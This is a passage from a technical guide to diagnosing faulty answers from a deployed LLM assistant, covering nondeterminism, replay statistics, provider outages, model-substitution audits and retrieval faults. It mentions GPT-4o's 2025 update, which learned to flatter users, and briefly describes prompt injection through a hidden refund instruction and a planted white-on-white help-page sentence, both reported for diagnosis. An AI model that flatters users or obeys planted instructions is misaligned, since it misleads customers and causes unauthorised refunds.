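An engineer can still make a rough estimate and revise it as evidence comes in. Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic. For each layer, the engineer multiplies the probability before the evidence (the prior) by the chance of seeing that evidence if the layer were at fault (the likelihood). Dividing each product by the sum of all five makes the new probabilities add up to 1:

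P(layer | evidence) = P(layer) × P(evidence | layer) ÷ the sum of these products over all five layers

The priors and likelihoods below are illustrative guesses. The first piece of evidence is that the message was fluent and wrong. The second is that the strange link appears in the logged context.

| Layer | Prior | Likelihood of a fluent wrong answer | Probability now | Likelihood of the link in the context | Probability after both |
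|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 15% | 0.8 | 15% | 0.01 | 0.3% |
| Data | 30% | 0.9 | 33% | 0.9 | 65% |
| Prompt | 20% | 0.8 | 20% | 0.05 | 2% |
| Filter | 10% | 0.6 | 7% | 0.01 | 0.2% |
| Integration | 25% | 0.8 | 25% | 0.6 | 32% |

For data, the first step is 0.30 × 0.9 = 0.27. The five products add up to 0.81, and 0.27 ÷ 0.81 is 33%. The fluent wrong answer barely changes the probabilities, because any of the five layers could easily have produced one. A long argument over how convincing the message sounded is therefore usually a waste of time.

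The link in the context is far better evidence because the layers differ so much in how likely they are to put it there. A bad help page would nearly always do so. Integration gets 0.6 because a faulty connector might insert the link into an order record that the model then reads, but a plug-in might instead add it after the model has finished. A bad instruction usually changes what the assistant promises and only occasionally contains a strange address, as when the manager pasted in a test site by mistake. If the model had invented the link, or a filter had added it to the reply, it would be in the context only by coincidence.

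The engineer shouldn't rely too heavily on the 65%, because it depends on the starting estimates. Someone who had seen many plug-in failures might start with 10% for data and 45% for integration. With the same likelihoods, that person would end at 26% for data and 70% for integration, the opposite ranking. Both engineers would give the other three layers a combined probability of about 3%, so they can agree to leave the model alone for now and find out which part of the context held the link.

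If it was in a help page, and the engineers judge that nine times as likely under a data fault as under an integration fault, the first engineer's odds for data over integration rise from about 2:1 to 18:1. The second engineer's rise to a little over 3:1, so the two would now agree on what to test first.

If the link had been missing from the context, the probability that the data was the source would have dropped to 6%, but no other layer would have risen above 35%. Failing to find the link is therefore much less decisive than finding it, and it only counts as evidence if the search was thorough. A log can contain an address in encoded form, or the model may have assembled the address from a domain name in one passage and a page name in another. The engineers should therefore search for the domain and page names separately as well as for the full address.

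Multiplying in each piece of evidence assumes that the pieces are independent once the layer at fault is known. Two alerts from the same faulty log, for example, are not independent and should count once. The percentages also assume that exactly one layer is at fault, but some failures need two faults at once. Engineers can test for these by altering several layers together.

### Why the same request gives different answers

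The next step is to run the request again and see whether the bad answer returns. In practice, answers vary between runs even with the temperature set to 0. Many people expect identical answers at that setting because the software always picks the most probable next token.

This happens partly because computers store most of a model's numbers with limited precision, so rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A language model performs an enormous number of such additions for each token.

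A customer's answer from a language model can depend on how many other people are using the server, even though nobody's text leaks into anybody else's. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains why. For efficiency, a server handles requests together in groups called batches, and the low-level programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide up their sums differently for large and small batches. The paper shows that a common explanation, that parallel cores finish in varying order and their results are added in that order, is mostly wrong for language models. A graphics processor that repeats the same multiplication on the same data returns exactly the same result every time.

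To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent one request, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". A tiny rounding difference had changed which of two closely matched tokens the model chose, and every later token depended on that choice. The difference is harmless here, but a customer might well complain if the two closely matched words were "received" and "approved".

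Once the company replaced the kernels with versions that add in the same order for any batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new kernels were slower. On a smaller model, a test that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the improved version.

Other researchers have found more sources of variation and ways to remove them that take less computation. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds that results also vary with the number and type of graphics processors, especially in models that write out long reasoning before they answer. *Vosti* (2026) points out that fixed kernels aren't enough if the server software feeds them different input, for instance by reusing stored work for the opening of a prompt on one run and recomputing it on another.

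*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that a change in server load alone altered a model's answer on 33 of 1,319 school maths problems, or 2.5%. The deterministic modes of two popular serving programs took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings, while the paper's own method took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. *LLM-42* had suggested in January 2026 that high overhead may be why companies used deterministic operation mainly for debugging and verification. If so, faster methods could bring it into ordinary service.

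A team that uses a hosted model can't rely on any of this yet. *GYROval* (2026) notes that hosted services don't guarantee determinism, and quotes a warning about this from Anthropic's documentation. Fixing the random seed doesn't solve the problem because, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, the seed controls the random choice of tokens and doesn't affect the batch.

Sometimes even the temperature setting is unavailable. On Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic released in October 2026, a request that sets the temperature can return an error, which at least makes the problem visible. DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts the setting and ignores it, according to the documentation quoted in *Wrong and More Confident* (2026). *Wrong and More Confident* also reports that sending the model the same request twice with the temperature set to 0 produced the same final answer with two different derivations.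 An investigator who didn't know the model ignores the setting could wrongly report that the tests ran at temperature 0.

A company that runs its own model can switch on a deterministic mode, which makes some tests much cleaner. If removing a help page changes the answer, the engineer knows that rounding and batch size didn't cause the change. But the mode can't show how often customers saw the fault. All 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's deterministic answers were identical, so a variant that normally appears in 8 of 1,000 answers would appear in all of them or none. To estimate the rate, the company needs to replay the request with the settings in force when the customer wrote, including the original temperature.

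### How many replays are enough

Because answers vary, the engineers need to know how many clean replays would count as evidence. Let p be the share of replies in which the fault appears. One replay misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent replays all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% gives the number needed for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

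The value of n is 149 for a fault that appears in 2% of replies and 373 for one that appears in 0.8%, the rate at which "New York City" appeared.

The same formula can also show how common a fault could be if replays don't reproduce it. If the engineers run 50 replays and see nothing, the true rate could still be as high as about 5.8%, since a fault that common would fail to appear in 50 replays 5% of the time. For a shop that answers 1,000 refund questions a week, that rate would mean 58 bad messages a week. A report that says the fault could not be reproduced therefore needs to give the number of replays and the highest rate they leave open, so the reader can judge how strong the evidence is.

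Showing that a change removes the fault takes more runs than seeing the fault once. Suppose the engineers replay the request 149 times with the suspect help page and get three bad answers, then 149 times without it and get none. Even if the page made no difference, three bad answers among the 298 runs would all fall in the first group about 12% of the time. With five bad answers against none, the figure falls to about 3%. At a fault rate of 2%, the engineers should expect to need about 250 runs in each group to get five bad answers with the page.

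It helps to alternate runs with the page and runs without it. If all the runs with the page happen on a busy afternoon and all the others at night, server load could explain the difference. Load can also make the formula unreliable, because the formula assumes that each replay is as likely to show the fault as the original request was. If the shop's link check times out only under heavy traffic, 373 replays at three in the morning may miss the fault, and so might 3,000.

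A replay that calls the live order system could issue 149 real refunds. Engineers usually prevent this by feeding the model the recorded tool results instead of calling the tools again. This also keeps the input constant, but it tests only what happens after the tool has replied. To test the connector, they have to run it separately against a copy of the database.

### Restoring everything the original run depended on

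A replay also has to start from the same state as the original run. For a single question, this mostly means using the same context, model version and settings. An agent that has been working for an hour is harder to replay, since it may have changed files, opened connections and received dozens of tool results. Engineers often save a snapshot of such a system, restore it later, and compare hashes to confirm that the copy is exact.

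Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested whether an exact copy behaves like the original. They took snapshots at 24 points partway through tasks in a simulated environment where tools fail at random. A fixed script chose every action, so a language model's variability could not affect the result. The restored snapshots were byte-for-byte identical to the originals, but the restored run departed from the live one in 9 of the 24 cases when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 of the 24 when 20% failed.

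A computer usually takes its "random" numbers from a fixed sequence that a seed determines. The snapshots didn't record the program's position in this sequence, so the restored run drew different numbers and its tools failed at different moments. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored the position as well, none of the 24 cases diverged at either failure rate.

Comparing replays with one another is not enough to show that they reproduce the original run. In their experiment, Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored each snapshot five times with the same seed, and the five copies agreed in all 24 cases, including those where all five differed from the live run. Agreement shows that the replays started from the same state, but that state may be wrong. It is better to compare an unaltered replay with the recorded original before changing anything.

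The experiment is small and doesn't show how much such differences matter in practice. Zero divergences in 24 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%, by Pakhomov and Nijkamp's two-sided limit, and they caution that the cases were not a random sample. The final result of the task never changed either, because the script retried until each tool worked. A real model might react to a failed call by giving up or guessing, but the experiment didn't test that. The shop should record random events as well as text. If its link check timed out on the original request, a faithful replay has to make the check time out again.

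Replaying requests to a hosted model can also mislead. Pakhomov and Nijkamp re-sent identical requests, with the same seed, to a model run by an outside company. None of the four comparable calls reproduced its earlier answer, whereas all 34 did on a system they controlled. Some models also return blocks of reasoning that the deployer's software sends back on the next turn. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5.5's blocks work only in the account that produced them or one linked to it. If another account sends them, the service drops them before they reach the model, and the request still succeeds. An investigator who replays a conversation from a separate test account may therefore test a shorter context than the customer's without getting an error message.

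Claude Fable 5.2 has a stricter rule. It returns an error if somebody edits the system prompt or an earlier message and then sends back a later reasoning block. The engineer can leave the block out, but the replay then differs from the original in both the edited prompt and the missing block. A fair comparison needs a second replay that also omits the block but keeps the old prompt.

Providers also withdraw old models. Anthropic gave two months' notice that it would remove Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its service on 30 November 2026. A shop that used the model in October and put off its replays until December would have to test a different model or find another host for the old one.

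When an agent takes several steps, the engineers also have to decide where to restart it. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, uses an example close to the shop's. A customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund, and the agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, sends the money and writes a confirmation. The step that sent the money only carried out an earlier decision. Shah reports that when another AI was asked to read the transcript and identify the step at fault, the best method was right about 14% of the time on a standard test.

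Shah's alternative is to keep the recorded steps up to some point, let the agent choose again from there many times, and count the bad outcomes. Restarting early gives the agent a new chance at every later step, so an irrelevant early step can seem important. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which choosing again still makes a clear difference to the result. In the example, this is the decision to refund. The method found the right step in a small artificial test where the answer was known in advance, but it has not yet been proven on real incidents. Because it identifies a step rather than a layer, the engineers would still have to examine the context at that step to see whether the instruction to refund came from the customer, a help page or the system prompt.

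## Testing the model and the servers that run it

Suppose the trace shows the false approval and the strange link in the model's raw output but not in the context. The model therefore produced both, but it may simply have made them up, with nothing changed since last month. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, the software developer Simon Willison noted in August 2025 that complaints about declining model quality often turn out to be unfounded. When such a complaint is justified, the cause can be any of three faults, each with a different remedy.

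| Fault | How it happens | What users may notice | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed weights | The provider trains the model further and releases the result, sometimes under the same name | A new tone or new habits on many subjects, for everyone who gets the update | Send the same context to the older version |
| A different model | A provider or reseller redirects the name to another model, or answers some requests with a cheaper one | Different knowledge, style or speed | Compare many answers with those of a trusted copy |
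| Correct weights run incorrectly | Requests reach a badly configured server, or the software that picks tokens has a bug | Stray characters, broken code, or lapses that come and go | Send the same context to another host of the same model |

### Changed weights: the flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

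The update came from reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Which response scores highest depends on how much each signal counts. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 for accuracy and 0.5 for popularity with users, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If accuracy makes up 90% of the total and popularity 10%, the honest reply scores higher, 0.77 to 0.63. At 60% and 40%, the flattering reply does, 0.72 to 0.68.

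These numbers are invented, but OpenAI suspects a similar shift. It had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and newer data. OpenAI believes these changes, each of which had looked good on its own, together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

The checks before release gave mixed results. OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Their approval was weak evidence against sycophancy, because users may like a model that tells them what they want to hear. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead with the update. The company expected the change to be subtle, so it didn't make a point of announcing it.

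By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Because the prompt edit came first, an investigator could wrongly blame the prompt, when the fault was in the weights. An instruction can offset a habit learned in training, so an improvement after a prompt edit doesn't show that the old prompt caused the problem. A rollback is better evidence that an update caused it, but it can't show which of the update's changes were responsible.

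OpenAI also expanded its explanation. Its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A longer post a few days later described a combination of changes and called this an early assessment. To separate the effects of these changes, OpenAI would have to train several versions of the model, each without one of the changes. Neither post reports such an experiment, and nobody outside the company could run it.

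Outsiders can still compare whole versions of a model. Many providers offer dated versions, and a deployer can pin its product to one so that new releases don't reach it automatically. If the shop alternates between the old and new versions when it resends its recorded contexts, and only the new one produces the false approvals, the update is the likely source. The shop should use the same system prompt in both sets of runs. It should also call the model directly, because a consumer app such as ChatGPT adds its own prompt, which may also have changed.

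### Correct weights, faulty servers: Claude in 2025

In August and early September 2025, Claude users got bad answers from models whose weights hadn't changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the bad answers to three overlapping faults in the systems that ran the models. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's graphics processors and Google's TPUs. Customers reach it through Anthropic's API (the interface other software uses to send requests) or through cloud platforms, including Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI.

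| Fault | Start | Known effect | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, rising to 16% in the worst hour | 4 September |
| Corrupted tokens | 25 August | Some requests to Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August, and to Sonnet 4 until 2 September | 2 September |
| Compiler bug | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, and possibly some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

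The routing error sent some ordinary requests to servers set up for contexts of up to a million tokens. At first it affected few people. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic sent many more requests to those servers, and the share of misrouted requests peaked on 31 August. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

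The routing was also "sticky", so once a request had gone to a wrong server, the follow-up messages usually went there too. One customer could therefore get repeated bad answers while a colleague with the same question noticed nothing. In the shop, this would look like a fault in one customer's stored notes. Replaying the conversation several times in new sessions, with the notes unchanged, helps to distinguish a server fault from a bad note, because a bad note should cause trouble on any server.

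The corrupted tokens were easier to recognise. A misconfiguration on the TPU servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never have appeared. An answer to an English question might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and generated code might contain an obvious syntax error.

### How the likeliest token disappeared

The compiler bug affected the step that picks the next token. Before the random draw, Claude's software keeps only the most likely candidates, enough for their probabilities to add up to a threshold such as 99%. This method, called top-p sampling, requires sorting the candidates, which is complicated because a large model's calculations are split across tens of chips.

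The most likely token should always survive this selection. In December 2024, Anthropic discovered that it was occasionally dropped on TPUs at temperature 0. The model calculated its probabilities as 16-bit numbers, which hold two or three significant digits. The compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, had converted some of the steps to 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven. As a result, steps that should have produced the same highest probability sometimes produced different ones. In a simplified example, one step records the highest probability as 0.6127 and another records the same token's probability as 0.61. If the software then keeps only tokens that reach 0.6127, it drops the most likely token.

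Anthropic added a workaround for this case. In August 2025 it fixed the precision mismatch in its code and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a second bug. To save time, the software found the most probable tokens with approximate top-k, a method that was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely candidates. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, it returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token.

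A bug like this could give the shop's customer a false approval. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 97% to "pending", 2% to "approved" and 1% to everything else. If the software drops "pending" before the draw, it chooses from the remaining 3% and picks "approved" two times in three. Retraining the model would not fix this, because its weights already strongly favour the right answer.

The bug was also hard to reproduce because it depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic eventually replaced the approximate method with an exact one that was slightly less efficient.

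### Why the diagnosis took weeks

Anthropic's evaluations didn't pick up what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. A fault that affects few requests is also hard to distinguish from chance variation. If a model normally scores 80% on a 1,000-question test, and 0.8% of the questions go to a server that halves its accuracy, the expected score falls by 0.3 points, while chance alone typically moves it by about 1.3. At 16% of questions, the fall would be 6.4 points and easy to see, but only if the test questions take the same route as customers' requests. Anthropic has since decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

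The company's privacy controls also kept its engineers from seeing examples they needed, especially conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. The reports they did receive were inconsistent, because each fault caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change, which had seemed routine.

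Anthropic's public account changed during the investigation. In its first notice, which Willison quoted, Anthropic attributed 56.5 hours of poor answers from Opus 4.1 to an update of the software that runs the model. On 9 September Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a log on its status page, listed two separate bugs, and three days later Anthropic added Opus 3 to the affected models. The postmortem of 17 September described three bugs. A deployer that had closed its own investigation after the first notice would have missed the routing error, which began almost three weeks before the fault described in that notice.

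Some engineers thought the remedies were incomplete. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check a small piece of code against a known answer. Hearn has a point, since a unit test could compare the approximate method with an exact one without relying on noisy quality scores. But it would have caught the bug only if it covered the batch sizes and conditions that triggered the bug.

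### Sending the same request to another host

A deployer can't inspect the provider's servers, but it can sometimes test the same model on another platform. The corrupted tokens, for instance, didn't affect third-party platforms. A shop that got Thai characters from Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's API could have sent the same contexts through Bedrock, and enough clean answers there would have suggested that the fault was in Anthropic's servers. The routing error did affect Bedrock, but it reached at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests there, about a ninetieth of the peak rate on Anthropic's service. Pinning a version wouldn't have helped with any of the three faults, because the pinned weights were already the right ones.

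However, healthy hosts also differ, which weakens the comparison. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five models on six serving packages, with the same weights, prompts, settings and type of graphics processor. Most of the scores were close, but a small DeepSeek reasoning model solved 78.5% of school maths problems on the reference software and 61.9% on Ollama. Its answers differed between the two on 27% of the questions. Pape and colleagues traced such gaps to default settings that differ between packages and to small numerical differences that grow as the text gets longer.

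If the shop's false approval appears on one host and not on another, the engineers know that something about the hosts matters, but not which host is running the model properly. Testing a third host can help, as can running the developer's reference software if the weights are public. The shop also needs to send each host the same complete context and settings, because a host may otherwise insert its own default prompt or temperature. If the fault is rare, the shop needs as many runs on each host as it would need to test a suspect help page.

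### When a different model answers

The company behind an endpoint (the address to which software sends its requests) can serve a different model under the same name. Sometimes it announces the change, as the hosting company Together AI did on 29 January 2026, when it recorded in its public changelog that requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 would go to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, an entirely different model. Some products also have a filter that switches models for safety reasons. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that ordinary operations can also change what an endpoint serves while an honest provider considers it the same model throughout.

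Other cases look like deception. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 endpoints from three unofficial resellers that claimed to offer well-known models. Eleven failed a check of the model's identity. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that a low score shows only that an endpoint behaves differently from the official one, and that even a close match with another model is evidence of substitution, not proof. They chose popular resellers, so the results are weak evidence about official providers.

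Asking a model for its name is a poor test, because a system prompt can supply any name. A better method compares many answers with those of a trusted copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, sent the same 25 prompts to both, about ten times each, which gave roughly 250 short answers per side. Their test counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt match. If A is the average number of matches between pairs of answers from the trusted copy, B the average between pairs from the suspect endpoint, and C the average when each pair takes one answer from each side, the distance is:

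D = A + B − 2C

When one model wrote all the answers, answers from opposite sides match about as often as answers from the same side, and D is close to 0. To judge whether a larger value could be chance, the software can shuffle the answers between the two sides many times and recalculate D after each shuffle. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value at least as high as the original, the test reports a difference.

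In simulations, the test caught a typical alteration about three times in four (median power 77.4%). The alterations included watermarks and quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models and found that 11 deviated from the weights Meta published. Each audit cost less than $1.

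Later results were less encouraging. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that for smaller models with 8-bit quantization, the test's power stayed below 20% and was usually near 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate. It also found that a difference in serving software alone could produce a false result.

The method struggles most when a provider substitutes another model for only some requests, since the averages barely move. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) was an early attempt to deal with this. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, score each answer separately by running the claimed model on their own machine and measuring how improbable it finds the text:

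z = (surprise of the answer − surprise the model would expect) ÷ standard deviation

An answer's surprise is the sum of the negative log probabilities of its tokens. The method first adjusts for temperature across the whole batch, because an honest provider's settings shift all the answers together. It then counts the answers with a z-score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than an honest provider's settings would produce.

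Mei and colleagues tested the method with 200 requests per audit. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 endpoints they treated as honest. When another model wrote 10% of the answers, the method detected this in at least 69% of audits in 13 of 16 settings. Two older tests, including an adapted version of the one from Gao and colleagues, detected nothing under the same calibration.

The three harder settings all involved the previous release of the claimed model. In one of them, the test's statistical power never rose above 7%, even when the old release wrote a quarter of the answers. Deployers are quite likely to suspect this kind of substitution, in which an endpoint sometimes falls back to the previous release. The method also needs the claimed model's weights, which rules out closed models such as Claude. It also flagged an endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt in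 79% to 99% of audits, so a positive result can come from the prompt layer.

*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) describes a way to check a closed model's identity using only one-word answers. When asked for a random number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47. Bruckner collected such answers from 165 models in four languages. With about 120 questions, the method rejected 10.6% of genuine models and accepted 10.6% of impostors. With the full set of questions, both rates fell to 7.3%. It requires a trusted endpoint for comparison and excludes models that always reason before they answer.

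Those error rates are too high for one test to prove that a provider is serving the wrong model. If one endpoint in 100 serves the wrong model, the 120-question version will catch it 89% of the time, but it will also flag about ten of the 99 that serve the right one. By Bayes' rule, only about 8% of flags are then correct. A flag justifies running a longer test and asking the provider about the result.

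### Catching silent changes

A deployer can also check whether an endpoint has changed by comparing its current behavior with its past behavior. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the first token in each reply. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, but two didn't answer and two said they couldn't share details, so the changes remain unconfirmed. The method works only where the provider returns probabilities. On OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers, 23% of the reachable endpoints did.

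*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that needs only the output text. It looks for prompts on which the model's two most likely tokens are almost tied, like "Queens" and "New York City" in the Feynman experiment. A small change to the model tends to break the tie, so an endpoint that used to give both answers begins to give only one.

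Each check collects three replies to each of five such prompts, and the team estimates that hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1. In laboratory tests, a changed model got a higher score than an unchanged one about 90% of the time. The team monitored 53 commercial endpoints over 23 days and found eight lasting changes, one of which matched Together AI's redirection of the Mistral model.

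The shop can use this only if it recorded its baseline before the trouble began. *KBF* (2026) adds that a stable history is hard to collect from resellers. An alarm doesn't show whether the provider changed the weights, the serving software or a hidden prompt. These tests are also so sensitive that many of the changes they detect may be harmless. But the alarm gives the engineers a date, which they can add to their list of recent changes and compare with the date of the first bad refund message.

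### What only the provider can find out

With enough runs, the shop can show that an endpoint behaves differently from how it did last month, from an older version or from another host. It usually can't tell which server, chip or software version handled the customer's request, whether that server was faulty at the time, or how many other companies had the same problem. It also can't test a server configuration that the provider has since replaced. The statistical tests compare patterns over many answers, so even a clear result doesn't show what produced a particular refund message.

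*DiFR* (2025) describes a stricter check, which compares the output with that of a trusted copy of the model using the same random seed. For most commercial services, this would require the provider's cooperation. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep system documentation and give it to incident investigators on request, but an ordinary customer may get much less.

The shop should therefore ask narrow questions. Throughout its three faults, Anthropic could truthfully have answered "no" to "Was the model updated?" The shop can ask whether the bad requests went to different servers from some good ones in the same hour, and for a list of every change to weights, routing, serving software and default settings in the preceding weeks, including those the provider considered routine.

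Even the provider may not be able to determine the source of a problem. Anthropic had full access to its own systems and still couldn't reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4, so it reversed the change there as a precaution. When Claude Code users complained again in early 2026, Willison reported in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) that the faults were in the product code around the models, not in the models themselves.

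## Testing the data: training, retrieved documents and memory

If the strange link was already in the context, the shop's engineers can stop investigating the provider's servers and find out how it got there. Data can reach an answer through the model's training, through retrieval from the help pages, or through memory, which here means the product's notes on the customer. Retrieval and memory both put text into the context, so a complete trace contains the exact words. Training data doesn't appear in the trace because training only changed the model's weights, perhaps months earlier.

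| Route | What the trace contains | Who is usually affected | First test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Nothing | Anyone who uses that version of the model | Ask the question with no documents or notes |
| Retrieval | The passage and the page it came from | Customers whose questions match the page | Remove or replace the passage and replay |
| Memory | The note, and ideally when and why the product saved it | One customer | Replay without the notes |

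### Missing, stale, false and planted content

Suppose the trace contains a help page with the sentence "We approve all refunds under $500 automatically." The sentence may be stale because the shop dropped that policy last year, false because an employee misunderstood the policy, or planted by somebody to change the assistant's answers. The words are the same in all three cases, so the engineers need the page's edit history. If the sentence dates from 2023 and matches the policy of that year, it is probably stale. If somebody added it last Tuesday through a supplier's login, in white letters on a white background, it is almost certainly planted.

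Content can also be missing, either because nobody wrote it or because the search failed to return it. Looking for the right page by hand shows which of the two happened.

Many deployers tell the assistant to say it doesn't know when the documents don't answer the question. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested this instruction on small models that received five passages per question. The instruction failed when the experimenters replaced the correct answer in a good passage with a plausible wrong one and shuffled that passage among four that contained no answer. Replacing two of five good passages with irrelevant ones did little harm by comparison, lowering accuracy on the questions the models answered from 56.9% to 54.9%. The instruction is therefore weak protection against a false help page, because the page does contain an answer.

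### Nine days of the wrong documents

Every help page can be accurate and the assistant can still give wrong answers, if the search returns the wrong pages. The lists of numbers that the search compares are called embeddings, and a separate embedding model computes them. The usual measure of how close two embeddings are is cosine similarity:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, and |a| is the length of a. A result of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they have nothing in common. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the question is (3, 4) and the right page is (4, 3), the similarity is (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96.

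Each embedding model converts text to numbers differently. Another model might represent the same page as (4, −3), and the page's similarity to the question would then be (12 − 12) ÷ 25 = 0, even though the page hadn't changed.

Paul and Nandy describe a similar failure at one of the companies in the collection of 150 incidents. A scheduled job rebuilt the search index with a new embedding model, text-embedding-3-small, but the system still used the old one, text-embedding-ada-002, to convert users' questions. The mean similarity between questions and retrieved documents fell from 0.78 to 0.41. Both models produce lists of 1,536 numbers by default, so the database compared them without an error. The search still returned its usual number of documents, most of them now irrelevant, and the language model wrote fluent answers from them for nine days, until a user complained.

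Paul and Nandy recommend checking search results before they reach the model and raising an alarm when the mean similarity drops below a threshold, which was 0.62 in their test system. A fall to 0.41 would have triggered the alarm on the first day. But the threshold has to suit the embedding model, and a smaller drop might go undetected. In another of their examples, an index rebuild left 40% of the retrieved documents irrelevant, and nobody noticed for eleven days.

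The shop can test for a mismatch in about a minute. An engineer copies a passage out of the index and searches for its exact text. The search should return that passage first, with a similarity close to 1. If it doesn't, the index and the search are probably using different embedding models. A replay with the recorded passages would miss this fault because it starts after the search has finished. The engineers therefore need to run the search again as a separate test, and they should do so before anyone rebuilds the index.

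### Did the documents contain enough to answer?

If the search is working, the engineers can examine the retrieved passages. They first look for the approval, the amount and the link separately, because each part of the claim may have a different source. Then they check whether the passages contained enough information for a correct answer.

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, made this second question precise. A context is sufficient if some plausible answer to the question follows from it, even if that answer is false. "We approve all refunds under $500 automatically", together with the price of the camera, is sufficient context for telling the customer that the refund is approved. Investigators can therefore use the test during an incident, before anyone knows the right answer. Contradictory or incomplete passages count as insufficient. If the question is which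 country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" isn't enough, since there is also a Paris in Texas.

Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro label 115 difficult cases that people had already labelled, and it matched the human labels in 93% of cases. A simpler method, checking whether the text contained the known right answer, did so in 81%.

The paper then used the automatic labels to study how models behave. The larger models did well with sufficient context, but with insufficient context they often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Retrieval made some models decline less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of declining fell from 84% of questions without documents to 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 19%. These models are two years old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

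The models also answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. Joren and colleagues believe this was mostly because the models had learned the answers in training. A shop could therefore have a broken search for weeks and still see many good answers, especially to general questions. Answers about its own policies would suffer most.

For a wrong answer, sufficiency and truth together point to different faults:

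| Were the passages sufficient? | Were they true? | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model misread them, or another layer changed the answer |
| Yes | No | Stale, false or planted content |
| No | Either | A missing page or a failed search, and a model that answered anyway |

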